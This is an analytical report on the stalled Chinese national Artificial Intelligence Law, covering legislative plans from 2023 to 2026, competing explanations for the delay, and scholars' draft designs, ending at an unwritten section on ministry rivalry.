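# Why China's national AI law stalled: the explanations and what the delay means for AI safety

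## What was announced, and what happened to it?

The Chinese government announced a national Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能法) in 2023 but has yet to produce it. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024, left it off the plan for 2025, and has never published a text. China therefore has no comprehensive AI law, meaning a single statute that covers the technology across sectors, and regulates AI through narrower rules. One of them, a July 2023 regulation on generative AI, requires companies to register any chatbot or image generator they offer to the public. Companies had registered 302 by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the year by a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

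Some analysts think the law was delayed because Beijing put economic growth and competition with the United States first. Others think Beijing preferred small, targeted rules, or that the people involved could not agree on what a law should contain. The delay matters for AI safety because a national law could place duties on the developers of the most capable models. In 2026 officials began to promise faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation, so the delay may be ending.

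### How a bill reaches the legislature

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature's permanent body, reviews and passes most national laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, sponsors most of the bills in the legislature's five-year plan, and the Supreme People's Court and the legislature's own committees sponsor some of the others, according to a translation by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows Chinese lawmaking. The AI Law was one of the State Council's bills, so it had to go through the cabinet's internal process before it reached the Standing Committee.

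A ministry writes the first draft. The State Council, China's cabinet, described the next steps in the notice issuing its 2025 legislative work plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). The drafting ministry must consult any department whose responsibilities the bill touches. If the bill would move duties between departments, create licences, spend public money or give tax breaks, the ministry also needs the consent of the bodies in charge of those matters. It then sends the draft to the Ministry of Justice, which reviews it, can return it for more work, and tries to settle disputes between departments, taking them to a higher level if necessary. The cabinet told the ministry not to let such disputes drag on. For a major bill that the Communist Party's leadership wants urgently, the Ministry of Justice can organise the drafting itself. The State Council submits a bill to the Standing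 Committee only after these steps are complete.

Both bodies issue a work plan each year, and a bill's rank in the plan roughly indicates how soon to expect it. The State Council has two ranks. The higher is a numbered list of bills "to be submitted" (拟提请) to the Standing Committee, each with the ministry responsible for the draft. The lower is a long, unnumbered list of bills the State Council is "preparing to submit" (预备提请), with no ministries or dates. The Standing Committee has three ranks: bills it will continue reviewing, bills it will review for the first time, and preparatory projects, which should be researched and drafted and which it may review if circumstances allow.

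None of these plans sets a binding timetable. NPC Observer points out that even the five-year plan, which needs the approval of the Party's central leadership, is a guideline that the Standing Committee adjusts. The State Council's lower tier of bills, those it is "preparing to submit", is an especially poor guide to timing. In 2023 that tier included a law on national development plans and a telecommunications law. The State Council scheduled the development plans bill for submission in 2025, and the legislature had passed it by April 2026. The telecommunications bill is still in the lower tier.

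### A named bill becomes a phrase

| Year | State Council | NPC Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Draft AI Law, by name, in the "preparing to submit" group | Five-year plan to 2028: AI's "healthy development" in a general clause, no named bill |
| 2024 | Draft AI Law, by name, in the same group | Preparatory projects on internet governance and AI's healthy development |
| 2025 | "Legislative work" for AI's healthy development, no named bill | Preparatory projects on unlawful conduct online and AI's healthy development |
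| 2026 | Accelerated "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development, no named bill | Preparatory projects on online violence and AI's healthy development |

The AI Law never ranked high on the legislative agenda. The annex to the State Council's 2023 plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 17 bills to be submitted, and the AI Law is not one of them. It is 25th of the 34 bills in the "preparing to submit" group, between a radio and television law and a pharmacists law.

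Press reports blurred the difference almost immediately. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) correctly reported that the plan included preparing a draft for review. But on the same day, 8 June 2023, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said the cabinet would submit the draft that year.

The same mistake recurred in 2024. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a note by an American law firm, states that the State Council would submit the draft to the Standing Committee that year. The note is dated 16 April, but the State Council did not issue its plan until 9 May, according to China IP Law Update's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). The plan listed 21 bills for submission, but the AI Law was again a preparatory project, as reported by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter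 on Chinese technology policy. Concordia AI's review of the year likewise describes the law as "under preparation". The government therefore missed no deadline by not submitting the draft in 2024.

The real change came in May 2025, when the State Council's plan for that year left an AI law out of both its 16 bills to be submitted and its 25 in preparation. The plan mentions AI legislation only in a short sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作 ("advance legislative work for the healthy development of AI"). That sentence does not commit the State Council to preparing a bill, let alone submitting one.

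The omission does not necessarily mean that the AI Law was abandoned. The State Council marked the published plan as abridged and told departments to keep studying projects that the plan leaves out. Other bills have dropped off the list and returned. The pharmacists law, which was listed next to the AI Law in 2023, was missing in 2025 and back in the preparatory group in 2026, as was a revision of the Product Quality Law. SESEC's *China State Council 2025 Legislative Work Plan* (2025), a bulletin from a European standardisation project in China, reported that insiders at the market regulator said the Product Quality Law revision was left out because the draft was not yet mature enough. Nobody has given a comparable explanation for the AI Law's removal.

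The 2025 plan's entry on outbound investment suggests what the vaguer wording can lead to. The State Council promised to "advance" legislation on it without naming a text, which is nearly the same wording it used for AI. A year later, the State Council's list named a regulation on outbound investment and assigned three bodies to draft it, while AI got only a longer sentence. The State Council can issue a regulation itself, whereas a law has to go through the legislature.

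That longer sentence is in the plan of 11 May 2026. In the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the cabinet promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and to improve rules on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, security and important uses of AI. The accompanying lists of 14 bills to be submitted and 28 in preparation still don't include an AI law.

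The legislature's position hardly changed in these years. The NPC Standing Committee's work plan for 2024, *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), lists AI at the end of the preparatory projects. The wording is almost identical in the plans for 2025, *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), and 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), where only the topic listed beside AI changed. The Standing Committee did not name an AI law in any of these plans or in the five-year plan, where AI appears in a clause about matters it will take up "at the appropriate time" if the Party's priorities require it.

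Items with a preparatory place in the legislature's plan can still advance. Four bills that had one in 2025, including a healthcare security law and a law on activities in Antarctica, had moved up to continued review in the 2026 plan. But these were named bills with a defined subject, while "healthy development of AI" could become one statute, several, or amendments to existing laws.

### What "stalled" means

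No official draft is public, so nobody outside the government can say how far the drafting got or whether a complete text exists. When analysts write that the draft stalled, they are describing only the removal of a planned bill from the State Council's list. The legislature did not reject the bill, and no official announced that work on it had stopped.

The texts circulating as the "AI Law" come from academics. A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced a model law in August 2023, which Stanford DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) calls an "unofficial scholars' draft". In March 2024, seven law schools followed with a second text for lawmakers to consider, as Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) reported. The second version of the model law came out a month later, and scholars at Zhejiang University added their own proposal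 in October 2026. These drafts are useful evidence of what Chinese legal experts want and where they differ, but not of what the State Council has written.

Observers differed over how much the 2025 wording mattered. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), a consultancy's note from the day after the plan came out, reported that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That describes the legislature's plan well but understates the change in the State Council's, which no longer included the bill. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) noted an apparent step back from the language of 2023 and 2024, but added that the shift might be more nuanced, citing the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who argued that the approach was evolving. It concluded that the law was still on the agenda but not urgent.

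Both readings fit the record as of mid-2025. The later plan supports Concordia AI's caution, since a government that had given up on AI legislation would have had little reason to promise more of it a year later.

### From research to "foundational" legislation

Official statements became slightly more supportive of AI legislation over 2026. On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong, told reporters that China would accelerate research on legislation for AI and for the low-altitude economy, the business of drones and other low-flying aircraft. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that she also promised regulations on airspace management within the year, whereas for AI she promised only research. According to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions for 2026*, Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee,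 also promised that month to step up research on AI legislation, while committing the legislature to revise its road traffic and price laws in 2026.

The legislature and the State Council both released their plans on 11 May (Xinhua, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026*, 2026), and the State Council's now included the word "comprehensive". Zhang's South China Morning Post article, *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future*, treated this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a "comprehensive law". It also reported that the legislature had listed AI as an item for review for the third year in a row. Both claims are somewhat overstated. The legislature listed AI as a preparatory project, to be reviewed only if circumstances allowed. The State Council promised comprehensive legislation (综合性立法), a looser term than "a law" that leaves room for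 more than one text.

Vice-minister of justice Wu Zeng repeated the commitment on 27 May. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported in English that the ministry would speed up legislation. *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, by a state television reporter (Ji, 2026), gives slightly weaker wording in Chinese. It says the ministry would speed up "researching and advancing" (研究推进) comprehensive legislation, so the research stage was evidently not over. On 16 September another vice-minister, Li Mingzheng, said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects so far that year. His examples, reported in *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (Qi, 2026), included a finance law and the road traffic revision but not an AI law. He named only a handful, so the omission is weak evidence that the ministry had not finished reviewing one.

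On 2 November, Chen (2026) reported in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* that Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice wanted AI-related legislation to go forward. The firmest statement so far came the next day from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry. Wang told a press conference that China would take stock of its experience in governing AI and speed up "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法) to build the main frame of a system of AI laws and regulations. More specific legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses would accompany it, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, added that China still had no dedicated national AI statute.

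"Foundational" sounds more like a framework law than anything in the State Council's plan does, and this time the word "research" was gone. The statement also came from the economic planners at the NDRC, which is notable but doesn't show that the NDRC is writing the bill. No ministry has been publicly identified as its drafter. Wang gave no date for a draft either.

Three days later, on 6 November, the Standing Committee closed its session. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026) lists what it passed, including a revised water law and a law against cross-border corruption. Both were listed for a first review in the 2026 plan, so a bill that reaches the legislature can become law within the year. None of the listed laws is about AI. The members' only vote on AI that day was to approve the agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

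## Did Beijing put growth and competition with the United States first?

The most detailed version of the growth explanation comes from Singer and Sheehan (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, they argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles. The leadership tightens control over the industry when it thinks China is technologically strong, and loosens it when it thinks China has fallen behind, so that companies can catch up. Singer and Sheehan place the delay of the AI Law in a loosening phase that began in late 2022.

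### A cycle of control and growth

The Communist Party wants both political control and economic growth, but strict rules for technology companies can increase control while slowing growth. Singer and Sheehan think which aim prevails depends on how confident leaders are in Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. When companies are thriving and growth is high, leaders think the economy can withstand a crackdown. When both are weak, leaders give up some control to restore growth. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

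| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States, catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | High, above all in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Investigations and fines; first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; AI Law delayed |
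| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | High after DeepSeek | Weak | Undecided |

A comprehensive AI law gained support during the crackdown, when regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion and halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group. Singer and Sheehan write that the confidence and desire for control behind the crackdown also contributed to the growing discussion of a national AI law.

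OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones. A month earlier, the United States had restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train large models. The restrictions turned out to do less damage than people feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. The economy was also in trouble. Growth in 2022 was the second-lowest in at least forty years, property investment fell by 10%, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

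Singer and Sheehan conclude that China delayed the AI Law as part of a broader push for development. They state this in one sentence of a long paper and cite no official or document that links the delay to the economy. The link is an inference based mostly on how regulators handled a different set of rules in the same period.

### How the generative AI rules softened

Those were the 2023 rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. The draft required generated content to embody "Core Socialist Values" and banned fake, violent or obscene content. Developers also had to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, a requirement Singer and Sheehan call effectively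 impossible to meet. Three days after the draft came out, Irene Zhang asked in *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) whether the CAC could enforce it.

Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft. The final text, released in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The draft had required developers to guarantee the accuracy and diversity of their training data, but the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve it. The final text also exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

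The final rules were still demanding. Besides registering, companies must pass a security assessment before launch. They must ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Registrations rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, which Singer and Sheehan describe as an accelerating rate of approval. The monthly rate rose less sharply, from about 14 to about 20, because the 2023 total covers only the months after the rules took effect in mid-August.

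Growth may not be the only reason for the easing. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have come to see chatbots as less of a political threat than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions.

Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, reaches a similar view of the 2023 rules for different reasons in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang points out that the Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little commitment to strict regulation. American chip controls and the economic slump further weakened its incentive to regulate strictly. Zhang thinks the final rules offered the public little protection and served mainly to signal to the industry that Beijing supported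 it.

Zhang's argument supports the claim that growth came first in 2023, but it also suggests that a preference for growth would explain a lenient law better than it explains the delay in passing one. If a law can signal support, a government intent on growth might want to pass one. Pressure from industry and scholars changed the content of the generative AI rules but didn't stop them, and the whole process took three months. Beijing could have softened the AI Law too.

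### Wang Hongyu's speech

The closest thing to an official explanation was a speech about the AI Law by Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang gave it on 11 July 2024 at a conference on internet law in Beijing. Geopolitechs recorded the speech and noted that an official in Wang's position needs the commission's approval to give one, so it carries more weight than a scholar's opinion.

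Wang acknowledged AI risks in areas such as personal data, liability and ethics, but warned against exaggerating them. He said too much emphasis on safety could hold back the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position. His guiding principle was that not developing is the greatest insecurity (不发展就是最大的不安全). The slogan was familiar in Party circles, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan had titled an analysis of the generative AI rules with a version of it.

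Wang's historical example was Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. He used it to argue that early legislation can hurt an industry, in this case British carmaking. He also compared the American, European and Chinese approaches to AI legislation and returned several times to competition between major powers.

Wang then described which legal tools he would use, starting with the least disruptive:

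1. Courts and lawmakers should first interpret existing law flexibly, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work.
2. For particular uses, local governments or the State Council should make the rules, as they had for internet-connected vehicles.
3. Where an urgent problem needs new law, the legislature should pass "small, fast, and nimble" (小快灵) legislation or amend existing statutes.

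He did not rule out a general AI law, which he said should deal with basic issues common to the whole field and fit with existing laws on data, cybersecurity and personal information. But little in his approach made such a law urgent, and Geopolitechs predicted, correctly so far, that China would not enact one for at least two to three years.

The speech is the best evidence for the growth explanation because in it an official links the order in which China should legislate to development and rivalry with other powers. It also fills part of the gap in Singer and Sheehan's account, because Wang wanted to avoid writing general rules too early, and a softer statute would not have solved that problem. But his office belonged to the legislature, and the draft was still with the State Council, so the speech is weaker evidence of why the State Council dropped it ten months later.

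### The timing after DeepSeek

The dates fit the cycle poorly. The State Council first listed the draft law in June 2023, when youth unemployment reached 21.3%, and listed it again in May 2024. On Singer and Sheehan's account, Beijing was loosening control throughout that time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones, and the leadership's confidence returned. Under a simple version of the cycle, Beijing would then have pushed ahead with the law, but the State Council took it off the list in May 2025.

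Official plans can lag behind decisions, and keeping a bill in the lower tier is easy. Work on the draft may have slowed long before May 2025, and Wang's speech is some evidence that it had. That would make the timing consistent with this explanation, but nobody has published evidence of when the drafting slowed.

Singer and Sheehan offer a different explanation: the two forces behind the cycle, confidence in Chinese AI and the state of the economy, were now pushing policy in opposite directions. Chinese AI looked strong, which favoured control, but the economy did not, which favoured leniency. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, the trade war with the United States threatened exports, and developers were short of advanced chips. Because the two forces conflicted, Singer and Sheehan declined to predict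 which would prevail.

That is a reasonable description of early 2025, but it makes the theory hard to test. If the two forces point in opposite directions, the theory is consistent with both a new law and further delay. Singer and Sheehan also say this was the first such split since 2017, but their own first era casts some doubt on that. Growth was steady then at about 6.5%, China considered itself behind in technology, and policy was permissive. Technological confidence seems to have mattered more than the economy in that era, which would suggest tighter control after DeepSeek.

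Beijing did tighten control in 2025, through measures that needed no new statute. In March regulators adopted rules that require companies to label AI-generated content. Provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some of its employees reportedly handed in their passports. The cycle may therefore describe fairly well how strictly Beijing treats AI companies but be a poor predictor of whether it passes an AI law.

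### Did strict rules hold companies back?

The growth explanation concerns what officials feared a law would do, whether or not they were right. Sheehan (2026) has since argued, in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, that regulation did much less harm than its opponents expect. Sheehan was responding to American politicians who say that regulating AI would let China take the lead, and argues that China largely caught up during four years in which it had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations.

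The rules made some companies wait several months for approval and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial uses. But Sheehan thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than regulation. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build large systems. Having more money and chips has since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused China's progress.

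Sheehan calls China's AI rules "burdensome," while Angela Zhang calls largely the same rules "lenient." Both can be right, because much of the burden comes from political censorship, which does little to protect the public from other harms.

The argument only partly weakens the economic case for delaying a law, because China caught up without a comprehensive statute and under rules that regulators had already softened. Sheehan partly credits this approach for the success, noting that China issued narrow regulations quickly and refined them, while the European Union passed one broad law. An official who shared Wang's worries could agree with Sheehan and still prefer to wait.

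### Does the 2026 acceleration fit?

If growth and competition explain the delay, one or both should have changed by 2026, when officials promised faster legislation. Statements by the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, give the cycle some support. At a press conference on 31 July, its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報. Jiang said AI-related industries were growing by more than 30% and that the country's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier. Another NDRC official said the economy had recovered over the first half of the year despite a dip in April. Singer and Sheehan expect more control under these conditions of technological confidence and economic recovery.

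However, the evidence fits this explanation only loosely. The same official admitted that the economy still faced difficulties, and economic planners have reasons to sound optimistic. Sheehan's point about the renewed American advantage also counts against the explanation, since a leadership that felt it was falling behind should be loosening its rules.

Concern about jobs may be a better explanation. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by how much each worried them. The effect on employment rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but official documents also began to give employment more attention. The five-year plan published in March 2026 calls for a comprehensive response to AI's effect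 on employment, and Jiang raised the effects on jobs and the economy at the July press conference.

In 2023 high unemployment was a reason to go easy on AI companies, because the economy needed them. By 2026 the fear that AI would destroy jobs had become a reason to regulate it. A weak labour market can now push policy in either direction, but Singer and Sheehan's model of the cycle doesn't account for the push towards regulation.

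China still competes with the United States on AI, but competition doesn't decide its position on every safety question. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of the most advanced models and for tighter chip controls on China. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that official criticism focused overwhelmingly on how Amodei and others talk about China and addressed the slowdown itself only briefly. Chinese technology and policy circles were mostly sceptical of Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown was feasible. But in private conversations, some influential policy advisers expressed growing concern about the risks of advanced AI and an interest in slowing down.

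## Was the delay a choice of smaller rules or a failure to agree?

Soon after the State Council dropped the AI Law from its plan in May 2025, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued that China's approach to AI legislation was evolving, not stalling. Zhang, who works at the China University of Political Science and Law, led one of the unofficial drafts, so she does not oppose a single law. Other scholars think China urgently needs one, and some analysts expected the ministries to fight over it. The delay could therefore reflect a deliberate choice, a failure to agree, or some of both.

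### Smaller rules first

In essays for People's Daily and Legal Daily, which Concordia AI summarised, Zhang Linghan argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, so the loss of a named bill need not mean much. She read the vaguer wording in 2025 as a sign of a broader project, because AI requires changes across the legal system that one statute cannot provide. Lawmakers could add AI provisions to laws they were already revising, pass small targeted rules, and eventually build up to comprehensive legislation.

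China had moved from narrow rules to a broad law before. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, ministries governed the internet through narrow regulations for much of the 2000s and early 2010s, and the state then drew on those regulations for the broad Cybersecurity Law of 2017. Sheehan expected AI to follow the same path faster, with a draft law in late 2023 or 2024. That timetable was too optimistic, but the idea of passing a general law last predates the delay.

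Some of what Zhang Linghan described has since happened. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that in October 2025 the Standing Committee was about to consider an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law with provisions on the "safe and sound development of AI". The amended law now contains AI clauses. Zhang Linghan had also suggested using the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to deal with assisted driving. In its 2026 plan, the State Council promised to submit that revision to the legislature, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Ministry of Justice had finished reviewing it by September.

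The 2026 rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, show how the smaller rules work. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares the December 2025 draft with the final text of 10 April. The draft applied to all "human-like" AI, but the final text covers only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as a user's suicidal thoughts. The final text instead requires the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

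However, the regulators tightened protections for children by banning virtual partners and family members for minors and requiring parental consent for users under 14. The rules took effect on 15 July, about seven months after the draft came out. In that time, the CAC dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet and added new ones, without going through the legislature.

Chinese officials use "small, fast and nimble" legislation well beyond AI. Ji reported that vice-minister of justice Wu Zeng praised the technique at the same May 2026 briefing where Wu promised comprehensive AI legislation. Wu's examples included changes to the Food Safety Law and rules on supplying international cruise ships. The ministry evidently sees no conflict between small rules and a large statute. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine Liaowang, similarly describes local AI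 laws as scouting the way for later rules on AI safety.

This evidence is consistent with a deliberate change of approach but doesn't establish one. Zhang Linghan was interpreting the State Council's wording after the fact and, at least in Concordia AI's summary, cited no decision behind it. Regulators were also already issuing small AI rules before the State Council first listed the AI Law in 2023, so a preference for such rules can't by itself explain why the government planned a law and then dropped it.

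Statements by officials are better evidence of intent. Wang Hongyu, the legislative official whose 2024 speech ranked small rules ahead of a general law, returned to the subject in a 2026 journal article. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April that the article built on the thinking in his speech, without departing from it, and signalled new priorities. MLex describes Wang as a division chief in the research office, a more junior post than head of the office, so his views may carry somewhat less authority than the speech's reception suggested. Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times in March 2026 that legislating on AI was a problem for the whole world and that China had to balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it.

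In a parallel case, officials explicitly chose smaller rules. In 2025 a group of delegates to the National People's Congress proposed a law to promote the low-altitude economy. According to Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, national regulators agreed in principle, but said the industry was still at a transitional stage and that no other country had mature experience to draw on. They preferred to improve the law in areas of urgent need, partly through lower-level regulations. By May 2026 the Ministry of Justice was promising faster work on legislation for both AI and the low-altitude economy.

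The regulators' reasoning could apply almost word for word to AI, and the case suggests that "too early" can change to "faster" in about a year. But no comparable reply about the AI Law has come to light. Delegates have proposed the law repeatedly, and Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* noted that their calls made the front page of Legal Daily in June 2025. Changhao found no meaningful update on the law in the legislature's committee reports for that year.

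### Does China need one law?

Zhou Hui, who led the model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), thinks the smaller rules are not enough. In a journal article summarised in *AI Safety in China* #24 (2025), he describes the present system as a mixture of broad principles, sector-specific rules and low-ranking administrative regulations. He argues that regulators enforce it weakly, coordinate poorly and lack a clear division of authority. He wants a law that covers AI systems from design and training to retirement. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, because he thinks the risks affect society as a whole.

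The low rank of the existing rules causes practical problems. Zhong (2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* in the prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorate Daily, gives the example of books used to train AI models. The 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit developers from infringing intellectual property, but ministries issued them, so they rank below a statute. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, explained that courts can cite them when deciding how careful a developer should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone has infringed it.

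More ministry rules would not fix that, which supports Zhou. But Zeng proposed revising the Copyright Law and issuing judicial guidance, which is closer to Zhang Linghan's plan to amend existing statutes. The problem calls for legislation that ranks above ministry rules, though not necessarily a single AI law.

Zhou's point about coordination is harder to answer with more small rules, since each new one can add another procedure. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for the same app, one for each algorithm in it. Scholars at Zhejiang University published a proposal for an AI law in October 2026. Academics interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it addressed companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. A general law could therefore help some of the companies that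 a growth-minded government wants to protect.

Zhou admits, however, that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. The debate in spring 2026 showed this disagreement. Many publications discussed a possible law, but AI Safety in China also reported two articles in state media in April that opposed one. They argued that conditions were "not ripe" for unified national legislation and that a systematic AI law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

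Yao Xu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, took a similar position in an interview the following month. In Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao says a comprehensive law is "by no means the best path" and points to Europe as a warning. Many countries copied the EU's data protection law, but often took three or four years to change their own laws. By the time their rules took effect, the EU had begun to acknowledge problems with the original. Yao would rather adjust existing tools, and suggests reviewing the registration system for generative AI, under which nearly 800 models have been filed. Yao still thinks China could borrow the EU's practice of sorting AI uses by risk.

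Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou, also prefers to wait. In July 2026, Legal Daily interviewed Zhi and Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, for *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. Zhi said China should first legislate sector by sector and write a unified law when the time was right. Zhi thinks uses of AI differ so much between industries that a general law risks being reduced to empty principles, and that court cases and local laws can provide experience for a later national law.

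Zhi said the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how existing rules work in practice. These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify how much understanding is enough. Because AI will keep changing, a government could cite them to justify waiting almost indefinitely. Zhi also concedes part of Zhou's argument, since he wants China to give its rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessments a higher legal rank when appropriate, so that they carry more authority.

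Dai put more emphasis on the structure of the legislation. Dai thinks it should direct the industry's attention to important social values and set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Dai did not say that one statute had to do this, but clearer authority is also one of Zhou's main aims for a comprehensive law.

The scholars disagree mainly about when to pass a general law and how much detail it should contain. Zhang Linghan and Zhi both expect comprehensive legislation eventually, and Zhong describes an early consensus among academics that China should neither try to write an all-embracing law in one step nor leave the technology unchecked. Although the remaining disagreement may have given officials reasons to wait, scholars have no power to block a bill.

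### Four designs for a law

The scholars' drafts differ considerably in what they would have the legislature enact.

| Draft | Published | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| CASS | August 2023, revised April 2024 | National AI Office; permits for activities on a "negative list"; extra duties for foundation models |
| CUPL and other law schools | March 2024 | Duties graded by risk; stronger oversight of advanced AI |
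| Nanjing University | April 2026 | Short "basic law"; ministries and other bodies fill in the detail |
| Zhejiang University | October 2026 | User rights; less duplicated compliance and lighter burdens on small firms |

The CASS draft would change the present system most. Developers and providers would need government permission for anything on the negative list, while other activities would require only a filing. The draft did not specify how officials would compile the list. In Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, a collection of responses to the draft that Stanford's DigiChina project published in August 2023, Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. The scheme could therefore be permissive or strict, depending on what officials put on the list.

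Contributors also noticed that the draft had special rules for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt for many uses. Providers of these models would need to be overseen by an independent body made up mainly of outsiders. Qiheng Chen objected that the draft made no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may lack the money for continuous compliance. The CUPL draft was friendlier to open source, according to Concordia AI. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the CUPL draft's overall approach as risk-based, in contrast to the licensing and dedicated regulator in the CASS draft.

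The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the first two are about 30 pages each. It bans some uses of AI, defines high-risk ones and gives rights to people affected by AI decisions, but leaves most of the detail to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. This structure partly answers the objection that a general law would be too rigid, because officials could update the detailed rules without amending the basic law.

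The Nanjing text also resembles the "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, with more specific laws alongside, that the NDRC promised in November 2026, according to Caixin. The NDRC's wording is loose enough to fit other designs, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials are using the Nanjing text. But it suggests that the choice between small rules and one large law was less stark than the debate implied.

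### Did rivalry between ministries delay the law?

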